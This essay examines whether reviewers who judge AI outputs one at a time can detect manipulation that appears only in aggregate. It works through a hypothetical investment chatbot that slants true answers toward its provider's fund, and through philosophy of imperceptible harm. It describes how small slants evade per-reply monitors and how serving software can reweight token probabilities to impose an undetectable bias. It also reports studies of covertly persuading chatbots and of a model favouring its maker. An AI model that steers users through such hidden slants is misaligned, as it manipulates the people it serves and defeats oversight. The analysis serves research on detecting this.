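# Can Oversight Recognize Manipulation That Exists Only in the Aggregate of Benign Outputs?

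## What the question asks

To check an AI system for manipulation, a person or a program often reads its answers one at a time and decides whether each is acceptable. A system might pass every check and still, over many answers, steer a person or a whole population in a way that looks manipulative. It is unclear whether this can be manipulation if no single answer is manipulative, and whether anyone who reads the answers one at a time could notice it.

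Suppose an investment company offers its customers a chatbot that answers questions about money. One customer asks it 100 questions in a year. For each question, there is a true point that favours the company's own fund and an equally true and relevant one that favours an alternative. Every answer is accurate and mentions one of these two points. An even-handed chatbot would mention the point for the company's fund half the time, but this one mentions it 60% of the time.

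An even-handed assistant would have given about fifty answers of this kind instead of sixty. Nobody can say which ten are the extra ones, because an even-handed assistant might well have given any one of the sixty. Calling the year's advice slanted requires an even-handed baseline to compare it with. The example stipulates one, but in real life people would argue about it, since a fund that is cheaper than its rivals may deserve more than half of the mentions.

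### Three histories of the same slant

The customer's 100 answers could have come about in different ways. In the designed variant, the provider wants more money in its fund and has the assistant lean slightly toward it, without ever stating a falsehood. In the trained variant, training produced the lean without anyone asking for it, and the provider has not noticed. In the chance variant, the assistant is even-handed and this customer happened to have a lopsided year. A fair coin lands heads 60 or more times in 100 tosses with a probability of about 2.8%, so among a million customers of a perfectly fair assistant, some 28,000 would have a year at least as lopsided as hers. The variants differ in the policy, meaning the rule or disposition by which the system produces its outputs, which leans in the designed and trained variants but not in the chance variant.

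The incentive behind the designed variant is ordinary. According to *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025), portfolios from automated investment advisers often favor the operator's own funds, which earn it extra management fees, and clients mostly cannot see how the system makes its recommendations. Building a slant into a chatbot is also easy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". With a search engine that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot instructed to persuade, 61.2% did. With a chatbot also instructed to hide its intent, 40.7% did, and hardly anyone could identify the promoted books.

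The savings assistant is much milder than that chatbot. The closest comparison in the experiment is probably the one that placed sponsored books first and described them in neutral language. In that condition, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, a rate the researchers could not statistically distinguish from the search engine's. So the experiment supports the claim that a provider can design a slant that users miss, but it gives much less reason to think that a slant as slight as the savings assistant's would affect anyone's choices.

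*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the trained variant. In one of its tests, a user has an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. One well-known paper, on how employees can make a dull job more meaningful, tends to support taking the offer. Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, listed that paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to leaving the current job when the offer came from Anthropic. Any one of these lists could pass for a sensible one. Training does not always produce this bias. OpenAI's models showed none in the test, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Fable 5 also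 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in over half of its answers about an Anthropic offer, which is more than the savings assistant does.

Language models also show unrequested leanings in finance. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that models differ in which investments they prefer, by sector, company size and recent price trend, and that they often keep a first judgment despite counter-evidence.

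An outside auditor who can only ask a model questions cannot tell whether its slant was learned in training or added by the software that serves it. Camargo (2026) proves this in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* with a short construction. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the serving software can multiply those probabilities by its own factors before it draws a word. If the model's distribution is P and the provider wants Q, the factor Q/P produces Q exactly, as long as P gives some probability to everything that Q does. To simplify, treat each of the savings assistant's answers as one draw between two points. A factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 on the point for the provider's fund, and of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 on the other, turns an even-handed model into the slanted assistant. The auditor would see the same outputs from a model trained to have that slant, so she needs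 something more to tell the two apart, such as access to the serving software.

### Manipulation, persuasion and coercion

Writers on the subject usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives fairly standard definitions. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and succeeds only if the reasons survive the other person's scrutiny. Coercion forcibly restricts what the person can choose. Manipulation leaves the options in place but bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

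A savings assistant would be persuading a customer if it compared the fund's fees with those of its rivals and disclosed that the provider profits from the fund. It would be coercing her if it froze her account until she bought. On most views, it would be manipulating her if it told her that everyone her age already owns the fund and that she is about to miss out. The assistant in the example fits none of these categories neatly. It offers true and relevant reasons, as a persuader does, but in the designed variant its goal is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) allows that even someone who presents only accurate information might manipulate by choosing what to include.

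The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges disagreement about where to draw the line. Philosophers variously define manipulation as hidden influence, trickery, pressure or carelessness about reasons, but they mostly agree that it need not harm its target. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman from going back to an abusive partner. She is better off, but it still seems that he should have found another way if there was one. Likewise, even if the provider's fund is excellent and the customer ends the year richer, she may still have been manipulated.

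### What a reviewer of single outputs does

An output is one answer or action of an AI system, and a series is several outputs considered together. Per-output review is oversight that judges each output without reference to the others. The reviewer can be a human rater, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories such as "acceptable" and "manipulative"), or a grading model (a language model instructed to judge other models' outputs).

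Akbulut and colleagues used people and a grading model to look for eight manipulative cues in model replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, making someone doubt their surroundings or their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Crowd-workers, experts and the researchers labelled replies, and the researchers used those labels to check the grading model before running it on the conversations from their public-policy experiments. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model writing them had instructions to use such cues, and in 8.8% when that model had only a hidden goal. These percentages cover thousands of replies, but each reply was judged separately. If none of the savings assistant's 100 answers contains a cue, its score is zero, even if the answers are manipulative when taken together.

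Automated checks in live use can have the same limit. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) presents a gate that inspects a system's text outputs for manipulation in personal relationships, and warns deployers that the gate does not cover sustained interaction.

Judgments of single outputs can still reveal a pattern across a series if someone compares them. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) had six models choose a side on 220 contested questions, then had two grading models judge their advice one reply at a time. The models' lean toward their own side appeared only when the researchers compared replies to users who disagreed with the model's choice with replies to users who agreed. Models one-sidedly criticized the user's position in 46% of replies when the user disagreed and 16% when the user agreed. A reviewer who had to pass or fail each reply separately would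 not have made that comparison.

### Three senses of "benign"

People who call an answer benign may mean that it does no harm, that its content is acceptable, or that it is not manipulative. An answer can be benign in one of these senses and not in another. An answer that gives the wrong fee has unacceptable content, but it does no harm if the customer never acts on it. An accurate answer about the fund's record can do harm if she buys a week before the market falls. An assistant that keeps bringing up a customer's fear of ending up like her penniless aunt might get her to save more, which is good for her, without writing anything false or forbidden, but its method would still be suspect.

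Some experimental evidence supports treating harm and method separately. Akbulut and colleagues found that a model instructed to use manipulative cues used far more of them, but often didn't change people's beliefs or behaviour any more. In their finance task, participants divided a hypothetical $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. A model with a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive still influenced them more than static information cards did on most measures. The absence of manipulative cues in a text is therefore weak evidence that the text has little effect on people.

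For aggregate cases, it is useful to define a benign output more narrowly, as one that a competent reviewer who sees only the output and its prompt would rightly pass. That reviewer can assess the content and any manipulative technique visible in the text, but usually not the output's effect. The word "rightly" excludes mistakes, such as when a tired reviewer passes an answer that contains a false promise. A better reviewer would fix that problem, but the hard case is one where the reviewer made no mistake. Aggregate manipulation, if it exists, is manipulation attributed to a series of outputs, none of which would be called manipulative by itself.

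### How harmless parts make a harmful whole

Parts that are harmless on their own can cause harm together in three ways. The first is a sum, in which small effects add up. A leaking tap can waste several baths of water in a month, though no single drop matters. The best-known philosophical example is Derek Parfit's torturers, each of whom adds an amount of pain too small for the victim to feel. The second is a threshold, where little or nothing happens until the total passes a limit. A lift that carries eight people may not move with nine, although the ninth weighs no more than the others. The third is arrangement, where the harm lies in how someone has selected, ordered or combined the parts. A holiday album of genuine photographs can leave a viewer believing that it never rained, because whoever made it left out the wet days.

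The savings assistant could be any of these. Perhaps each favourable point makes the customer slightly fonder of the fund. Perhaps the points have no effect until she has heard enough of them to move her money. Or perhaps the problem is that sixty points on one side and forty on the other misstate the balance of reasons, whether or not they influence her. The difference matters because a sum requires each answer to have some effect, however small, while an arrangement does not.

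Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. Repetition can make a claim seem more credible, a request can be more persuasive once trust has grown, and details that a user disclosed for separate purposes can reveal more in combination. The same replies might have a different effect in a different order, and a later reply can undo an earlier one. Their position paper proposes these as mechanisms to investigate, so it shows that simple addition may be the wrong model but not how often it is.

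### Where outputs add up

The lowest level is a single answer, made up of sentences that may each be fine. The reading lists in the job-offer test belong here. They average between 4 and 14 papers per answer, depending on the model. A reviewer who checks one output at a time sees the whole list, but not the list the same model would have given if the companies had been swapped. Betley and colleagues suspect that the bias is also hard to train away because it cannot be measured from a single answer.

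The next level is the conversation. A per-output reviewer who sees one reply and its prompt may not know that the previous five replies pushed the same way. The level above that covers all of one person's conversations, as in the savings customer's year. As an illustration, Li and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking whether some disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but across sessions an assistant with memory learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them. The researchers do not claim that this happens in every system.

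Across a population, the answers can form a pattern even if no individual receives a series of them. If 100 customers ask the savings assistant one question each, about 60 of them hear a point in favour of the provider's fund, and each receives one accurate answer. It is not obvious who has been wronged. Pradhan and colleagues expect that assistants which lean towards their own positions will make opinion more uniform among the users of each assistant. They base this forecast on how the models answer single prompts, and did not follow any users over time. The chance variant mostly disappears at this level, because an even-handed assistant would stay very close to 50% over a million answers.

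*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats the number of outputs involved as a source of safety. In one of its illustrations, a system estimates how risky a chatbot's replies are over 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. To let severe harm through, the system would have to underestimate the risk on a great many of those 10,000 occasions, and only a narrow set of otherwise similar systems would do so. This is less reassuring when one disposition biases every answer at once, as with the savings assistant, than when each error has to arise separately.

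### Two questions in one

The question has two parts, whether there is any manipulation in the aggregate and whether a reviewer could know it, and the answers can differ. In the designed variant, somebody might say that each of the sixty answers is manipulative because of the intention behind it, although nothing in the text reveals that intention. The manipulation would then exist in every one of those answers but be visible only in the aggregate, and a reviewer of single outputs would still miss it. In the trained variant, nobody intended any manipulation, and it is contested whether a system can manipulate without intention. In the chance variant, hardly anyone would say that the customer was manipulated, yet her 100 answers could be word for word the same as in the other two variants.

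So the record of answers cannot by itself settle whether there was manipulation. A reviewer who sees only one answer has no sign of a slant. If she sees the customer's whole year, she can count sixty instances but still could not rule out an accident. If she sees the provider's written instruction to favour its own fund, she could identify the designed variant without reading any answers.

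## Contributions to harm too small to notice

One answer from the savings assistant may affect the customer too little for anyone to notice. An act is an imperceptible contribution if nobody could notice its own effect but many such acts together do serious harm. Philosophers have debated for decades how such an act can be wrong because of a harm that would have been just as bad without it. Their examples are mostly about pain, pollution and shopping, and their conclusions about harm may not carry over to manipulation.

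### The Harmless Torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares two groups of torturers. In the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have their own victim, who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim could notice, but by the end the victim is in severe pain.

Each of the Harmless Torturers instead presses one button that turns the switch once on every machine. Each switch is still turned a thousand times, so the victims suffer exactly as much as before. But none of the torturers makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, and each could truthfully say that nobody would have felt the difference if he had not pressed his button.

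In the Bad Old Days it is easy to say what each torturer did, since his thousand turns together put one person in agony. Parfit thinks that each Harmless Torturer acts just as wrongly, but it is harder to explain why. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, brings out the difficulty with four claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

- Whether an act is wrong depends only on that act's own consequences, given what everyone else does.
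- An act is wrong only if its consequences include harm that somebody experiences, or a risk of it.
- In some cases, many contributions together cause such harm, but one contribution more or less never changes what anyone experiences.
- Contributing in those cases is wrong.

Suppose an act can be wrong only because of its own consequences, and only if those include experienced harm. Then a torturer whose button changes nobody's experience does nothing wrong. Anyone who wants to condemn him must reject some part of this argument. Parfit mainly rejects the idea that only the act's own consequences count. Shelly Kagan, whose argument comes below, denies that acts can together cause experienced harm without at least one of them changing what someone experiences.

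### Parfit's five mistakes

Parfit thinks people excuse acts like these because of mistakes in "moral mathematics". *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell, 2021) goes through five such mistakes. One is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. By this reckoning, if five people save a hundred lives, each gets credit for twenty, so someone might join a rescue that did not need her instead of saving ten other people on her own. Another is to look only at the effects of single acts. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither assassin made a difference, yet together they killed him.

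People also ignore tiny chances. Parfit uses an estimate that one vote in a large, closely contested American state has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit to each American if that candidate wins, which could easily outweigh the trouble of voting. The two remaining mistakes are to ignore effects on a great many people because each effect is very small, or because nobody could perceive it.

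Parfit's remedy is the principle that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. To keep irrelevant people out of the set, he limits it to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If X fatally poisons someone, the victim would have lived if X and Fred Astaire had both acted differently, but Astaire is not one of the killers because X alone could have prevented the death.

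Parfit can also give a simpler explanation, because he believes that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. He argues for this by imagining a thousand people who each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will share it equally among a thousand thirsty men. Once the cart holds a hundred pints, one more gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little to notice. If an unnoticeable change cannot relieve a man's thirst at all, then 101 pints are no better for him than 100, and so on up to 1,000. A whole pint would then relieve his thirst no more than a tenth of a pint would, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that someone can mind his thirst slightly less without being able to tell. In the same way, each Harmless Torturer adds a little pain for each of a thousand victims, and the total is as much as he used to inflict on one victim.

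Parfit separates the two explanations by imagining that only one torturer acts, on a day when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. The torturer presses his button once. He is as guilty as before if his guilt depends on the total pain he adds, but he may be innocent if it depends on belonging to a group that does harm. Parfit is inclined to think the torturer acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree, so he prefers to rely on the less controversial principle about sets.

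The principle does not settle which acts belong to the set, though, as Nefsky (2015) argues in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. A torturer can reply that his act made no difference to the pain and so is not among the acts that together caused it. Defining the set as the smallest group who could have spared the victims by acting differently does not help, because if one act more or less never matters, no exact number of torturers is the smallest that would have been enough. Nefsky reports that Parfit admitted in 1986 that his attempts to define the set had failed. In an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) went further, writing that "the mistake was mine" and withdrawing the claim that the effects of sets of acts ever matter in their own right.

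Nefsky also considers Christopher Kutz's proposal that people belong to the set if they act with the intention of doing their part in a shared project. Suppose two friends have a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other fetches the drinks. Kutz holds that both owe the gardener something, because the picnic was a joint project. His proposal would cover torturers who see themselves as a team, but it would not directly cover drivers who pollute the same air without a common purpose. Nefsky also points out that the friend who fetched the drinks did nothing she shouldn't have, so it is unclear why taking part should make an act wrong if the act makes no difference.

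### Kagan's hidden triggers

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that single acts are enough after all. He writes for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. His argument has five steps:

1. When many acts together do harm and each seems to make no difference, either some of them trigger a noticeable change and the rest do nothing, or every one of them makes a change too small to notice.
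2. If there are triggers, and a person does not know whether her act will be one, her act carries expected harm: the size of the harm multiplied by the chance of triggering it.
3. A series of steps cannot lead to a noticeable difference if every step is unnoticeable.
4. So all of these cases contain triggers.
5. So every act in them carries expected harm, and nobody should do it if that outweighs the expected good.

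Kagan illustrates the second step with a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. For a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales, there is a 1 in 25 chance that the total sold is an exact multiple of 25. In that case her purchase adds 25 chickens to the order, and otherwise it adds none, so in expectation she adds one. More generally, if *n* acts do total harm *B* and total good *G*, each act's expected harm is *B/n* and its expected good is *G/n*, so each act is expected to do more harm than good whenever *B* is greater than *G*.

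For the third step, he imagines one victim wired to a machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. At setting 0 the victim feels nothing, and answers no if asked whether he is in pain. If he cannot tell any setting from the one before it, he must give the same answer at every setting, so he would still answer no at setting 1,000, where he is in agony. Since he would in fact answer yes there, his answer must change at some setting, even if the first change is only from a firm no to hesitation.

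Suppose the full current causes 100 units of pain, and one of the thousand people expects all the others to flip their switches but has no idea where the triggers are.

| Triggers among the 1,000 steps | Pain added by each trigger | Chance that this person's step is a trigger | Expected pain from one switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 units | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 units |
| 10 | 10 units | 1 in 100 | 0.1 units |
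| 1,000 | 0.1 units | certain | 0.1 units |

The result is the same in every row because the increases at the 1,000 steps must add up to 100. Each of Parfit's torturers affects a thousand victims when he presses his button, so he does an expected 100 units of harm. Chappell observes that this is as bad as fully torturing one person.

The calculation depends on people not knowing whether their own act will be the trigger. If the torturer knows that the only trigger is the 500th switch and that the other 999 people will flip theirs, flipping his own has an expected harm of zero. Kagan accepts this consequence. Someone who learns that exactly 66 other chickens will be sold today, and that orders change at multiples of 25, does no expected harm to chickens by buying the 67th. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, sees a deeper problem and rejects the appeal to expected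 consequences. One of his points, according to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), is that people may know enough about the slack in a supply chain to be confident that they are far from a trigger. Their chance of making a difference could then be far below the average.

Expected harm can also disappear when someone else would act in the person's place. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) discusses Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who can accept a job developing chemical weapons and knows that an equally capable rival will take it if he refuses. The job matters a great deal, but George's acceptance makes no difference to what gets developed, so Kagan's argument gives him no reason to refuse.

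### Nefsky's reply from vagueness

Julia Nefsky answered Kagan in the same year, disputing the claim that a series of unnoticeable steps could never end in a noticeable difference. The claim resembles the sorites paradox, in which one grain of sand cannot turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that no number of grains could. That reasoning is wrong somewhere, but it is not obvious that one grain must be decisive. The same may be true of pain. According to Venkatesh, Nefsky thinks any thresholds are too vague for one drop of water, or one switch, to cross them. Nefsky regards the sorites as an unsolved puzzle that Kagan cannot use to prove that there is a trigger.

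Kagan had tried to preempt this objection. He says the sorites requires only that a single grain never makes a heap, which is compatible with each grain making some perceptible difference. His own argument concerns the victim's reports, and it seems undeniable that those must change at some setting. The dispute is over whether a change in what the victim says requires a change in what he feels.

Spiekermann gives a reason to think that a thousand switches could cause agony even if no single switch changes how the pain feels. A person can look at a row of colour patches and find each one indistinguishable from the next, although the two ends are plainly different. So "looks the same as" may not carry over from one pair to the next, and the same may be true of "feels the same as". On one account, this happens because the standard of comparison shifts slightly as the person moves along the row.

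The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan's side, arguing that philosophers have misdescribed these cases. Either many contributions make very small differences or a few trigger large ones, and the expected harm is much the same. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, holds that Nefsky has found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but has not shown that its conclusion is false. A lot depends on what vagueness is. If it is only ignorance of where sharp boundaries lie, then some contribution does make the difference, though nobody can tell which, and that is enough for Kagan's argument. If the world itself leaves the boundary unsettled, the article *Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* suggests that there may be no fact about whether one contribution played any causal part.

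Nefsky has another objection that does not depend on vagueness. Even if each act carries some expected harm, that harm may be too small to explain why the act seems seriously wrong. In Parfit's story, each torturer has a thousand victims, so the tiny effects on each victim add up. With only one victim, the expected harm of pressing the button once is a thousandth of a torture, which a modest benefit to the torturer might outweigh. Venkatesh mentions the possible response that people should revise their intuitions about how much such acts matter.

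### Differences that show only on average

Chappell distinguishes how a pain feels from what the sufferer believes about it, and points out that comparing two pains relies partly on memory, which does not keep every detail. So a pain could feel very slightly worse without the sufferer being able to tell.

A difference too small to notice might still show in averages. This argument is associated with Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, and Kagan credits their 1997 article *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* with an idea similar to his own. In Kagan's example, a victim who is asked repeatedly how he feels might report mild discomfort ten times in a hundred at one setting and eleven at the next. Neither he nor an observer would notice the difference from a few answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need almost 15,000 reports at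 each setting.

If averages shift in this way, the claim that no switch does anything is much harder to defend. But the argument does not prove that the averages shift at every step. It also does not rule out Nefsky's reply that being slightly more likely to say "mild discomfort" is not the same as being in slightly more pain.

### Counting risk instead of pain

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees with Parfit that imperceptible effects on many people matter but thinks his examples are too idealized. Parfit stipulates that the acts together cause the harm, but in real life often nobody can establish this. He also treats pain as if it stood for harm in general, and asks only whether an act harms someone, not whether it puts them at risk. Shrader-Frechette also doubts that he can rely on strict comparisons between pains while allowing that people make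 mistakes about their own pain, since it is then unclear how anyone would check the comparisons.

She worries most that talk of sets gives contributors an excuse, since each can say that the other acts in the set never happened. Between 1951 and 1962, American nuclear tests exposed about 400,000 servicemen to fallout. Thousands of them or their survivors later blamed the tests for injuries and deaths. When she wrote her article, courts had awarded benefits to only ten men, because claimants could hardly prove that all the exposures needed to cause the damage had occurred.

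Her alternative is to treat added risk as a harm in its own right. An act that moves someone closer to a dangerous threshold harms them by making later injury more likely, even if they feel nothing now. She cites an estimate that one rad of radiation causes about 0.0002 cancers, so an act that gives one rad to each of 5,000 people causes one expected cancer. This calculation doesn't require knowing who gets the cancer or what else the victims were exposed to. It resembles Kagan's, but it starts from measured risks and needs no proof that triggers must exist. Its weakness is that it depends on those measurements. Scientists have estimated the dangers of radiation at various doses, but no such estimates exist for an imaginary pain machine or for a chatbot's choice of one true point over another.

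### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own view is that an act can help bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of a Clinton supporter who sees her vote as real progress toward a Clinton victory, although she does not expect it to decide the election. Nefsky thinks this voter is "getting something importantly right".

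In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Kahn (2023) argues that someone has a reason not to act if her act could be part of what causes a harm, and if the harm might fail to occur partly because too few people act that way. It must still be "up in the air" whether the harm will happen. A Harmless Torturer who arrives in the morning, before anyone knows how many colleagues will come, has a reason to go home. He has no such reason if the victims are already certain to suffer whatever he and others like him do.

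Fanciullo explains in *What Is the Point of Helping?* that Nefsky's account requires giving up the assumption that an act which makes no difference to an outcome must be superfluous. He argues that the account gives bad results in some cases. He adds that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it cannot be the reason Nefsky identifies. Spiekermann suggests a related view, on which the fault lies in the agent's attitude to risk. On this view, a contributor does wrong by ignoring the risk that her act, imperceptible in itself, will have a perceptible effect together with other people's acts.

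### Kahn's essentially aggregative harm

Kahn uses Nefsky's idea in a broader account of harms that nobody in particular seems to cause. She calls a harm aggregative if it results from many separate acts that nobody intentionally coordinates, and essentially aggregative if the outcome is worse than the sum of the wrongful harms that each act does alone. The people involved do not decide as a group or see themselves as acting together, so it is unclear whom to hold responsible for the whole outcome. She distinguishes three types.

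In a threshold case, acts push a quantity past a limit. Kahn's main example is climate change, which she takes to have several unknown tipping points. In an insignificant difference case, each act slightly changes a quantity, but only large changes in it matter. She puts the torturers here because turning a dial one notch increases the current but, as she describes it, not the pain. Her everyday example is gentrification, where no single well-off newcomer makes an area unaffordable for its poorer residents. In a compound case, harm requires several different ingredients. She cites Iris Marion Young's account of how zoning decisions, landlords' policies, government rules and common attitudes together leave urban single mothers in the United States at risk of homelessness.

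These types only partly match sum, threshold and arrangement. Thresholds are the same in both schemes. In a sum, every part does a little of the harm. An insignificant difference case looks similar, but none of its parts does any. If Parfit is right that pain can worsen unnoticeably, the torturers' case is a sum, and if Kagan is right, it is a series of thresholds. Kahn's definition excludes a plain sum of small wrongs, where the total is no worse than the wrongs added together. In compound cases, as in arrangements, it matters which parts come together. But a compound needs ingredients of different kinds, whereas the misleading holiday album contains only photographs and misleads because of the ones that are missing. The album also has a maker, who coordinates the whole thing.

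Kahn then asks what individuals should do. Banning every kind of act that sometimes adds up to harm would restrict freedom far too much, so she compares two narrower duties to refrain, one from Parfit and one from Nefsky. In her example, 20 people each release chemical A into a lake, 30 release chemical B and 40 release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but all three together, in any amount, produce a gas that kills six people. Parfit's principle requires only the 20 people with chemical A to refrain, because they are the smallest group that could prevent the deaths, while Nefsky's requires all 90 people to refrain.

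Kahn prefers the wider duty. She finds it unfair to single out the 20, who did nothing different from the rest, and she notes that the idea of a smallest group does not apply in insignificant difference cases. She also considers the wider duty more reliable, because the narrow one fails if a single person disobeys. If each person independently complies with a probability of 95%, the wide duty does prevent the deaths more often, but still only about 56% of the time, compared with about 36% for the narrow duty.

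That weakness fits her larger conclusion that restraint is mainly a stopgap for when serious harm is imminent. In the longer run, people have what she calls collectivization duties. They should work with others to set up, reform or maintain an agent that can prevent the harm, such as a government or regulator, and should adjust their efforts to what the others do. Such an agent can assign different tasks to different people and divide the burdens fairly. It can also settle which of several possible rules everyone will follow, so that people can count on each other to comply. Once it exists, people have to check that it does its job.

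### One answer from the savings assistant

Suppose the provider's fund charges more than its rivals and is no better. The customer will move her savings into it once she has heard enough points in its favour, and the move will cost her $600 in extra fees. By the end of the year, sixty answers have each given her one such point, and she has moved her savings. We can then treat each answer as one contribution to a $600 loss.

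Under Parfit's original principle, an answer is open to criticism if it belongs to the set of answers that together cost her the money. But suppose fifty-five points were enough to make her move her savings. Then she would have left them where they were if any six of the sixty answers had made the opposite point, and there are about fifty million ways to choose those six. Nothing singles out one of these sets as the one that did the harm, so the principle doesn't clearly settle whether any particular answer is open to criticism.

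Kagan's approach does not require anyone to find the set. If the decisive number was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, one more favourable answer had a 1% chance of being decisive. Its expected cost was therefore $6, and that of the ten answers beyond an even-handed fifty was $60. A provider that had studied its customers might arrive at a different figure. If they rarely move before hearing eighty points, one more answer to someone who will hear only sixty has an expected cost close to zero.

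Shrader-Frechette would count the added 1% as a harm even if the customer never moved, provided someone could measure it. No customer could report an effect that small, but a researcher could follow Arntzenius and McCarthy and look for it in the average ratings that thousands of customers give the fund after hearing one point or the other.

If Nefsky is right about vagueness, there may be no fact about which answer won the customer over, because growing fond of a fund has no sharper boundaries than growing more uncomfortable. On her later view, an answer could still have helped to cause the loss if it came while the customer could have decided either way. But this can be equally true of all sixty answers, including the fifty that an even-handed assistant would have given, so it counts against every favourable mention of the fund and does not distinguish the slant. Kahn allows a looser duty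 to refrain most of the time. This fits the example better because it limits how often the assistant makes such points without forbidding any one of them.

The designed variant falls outside Kahn's definition of essentially aggregative harm because the provider coordinates the answers and is responsible for the whole loss. The trained variant comes closer, since nobody chose the slant, although all the answers still come from one system. The definition would better fit a market where customers consult several firms' assistants, each of which favours expensive funds by too little to matter alone. Each firm would then have a reason to correct its own assistant while the harm was imminent, and a longer-term duty to help set up a body that could examine all the firms' answers together and act on the total. Even a careful reviewer could not do this by passing or failing one answer at a time.

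## When one agent makes all the small contributions

All sixty answers that cost the savings customer $600 came from one assistant run by one company. By contrast, each Harmless Torturer presses a single button and can't control the other 999. An agent who performs every act controls the total, which removes much of the puzzle about imperceptible harm. But that agent can still reach a terrible result through choices that each looked sensible.

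### Grouping small acts into a large one

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines taking a gas-guzzling car for a pleasure drive, and argues that global warming is not his fault because the drive does no meaningful harm. Spiekermann grants that a very short drive may have no noticeable effect. Citing Chrisoula Andreou, he replies that we can count the same drives as parts of a larger act, such as everything the driver emits in a year, which does have noticeable effects. By one estimate he quotes, the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country destroy more than six months of healthy human life.

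The driver can decide how much to drive this year, but a Harmless Torturer has no larger act of this kind to decide on, because he presses his button only once. Spiekermann therefore thinks the problem is much harder when the acts belong to different people. We could add up a thousand people's button presses and call the total one act, but nobody was in a position to decide whether to perform it.

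The savings company can also decide on the total. Suppose again that fifty-five favourable points are enough for the customer to move her savings. An even-handed assistant would reach fifty-five by chance in about 18% of years, and the slanted one would in about 87%. Choosing the slant therefore costs her roughly $410 in expectation, and this can be estimated without identifying which of the sixty answers caused the harm.

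### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, which White (2015) quotes in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, involves only one person. A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can try the different settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He may then leave it there or move it up by one and get $10,000. He can never move it back down.

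1. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so moving up by one earns him $10,000 at no cost that he can notice.
2. This is true at every setting, so he always has good reason to prefer the next one.
3. If he moves up every week, he reaches setting 1,000 after about nineteen years and has $10 million.
4. By then he is in so much pain, which will last for the rest of his life, that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

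His preferences are cyclical because he prefers each setting to the one before it but also prefers the first to the last. The standard theory of rational choice forbids such cycles, but each preference seems reasonable, and it is not obvious which one he should give up. White faces a similar problem when he passes a doughnut shop on the way to the train. One doughnut makes no real difference to his health, but eating one every time he passes would.

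### A stopping point fixed in advance

The self-torturer should clearly take some of the money and stop before the pain gets bad. But it is hard to explain why he should stop at any particular setting when the next one looks better. Quinn argues that he should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start, say 300, and keep to it. The plan gives him a reason to stop at 300 that he did not have at 299. Quinn thinks a reasonable plan still binds him if he correctly anticipated all the facts when he made it. Michael Bratman argues that the self-torturer should expect to regret abandoning the plan, because he would have little reason to keep to any later stopping point either.

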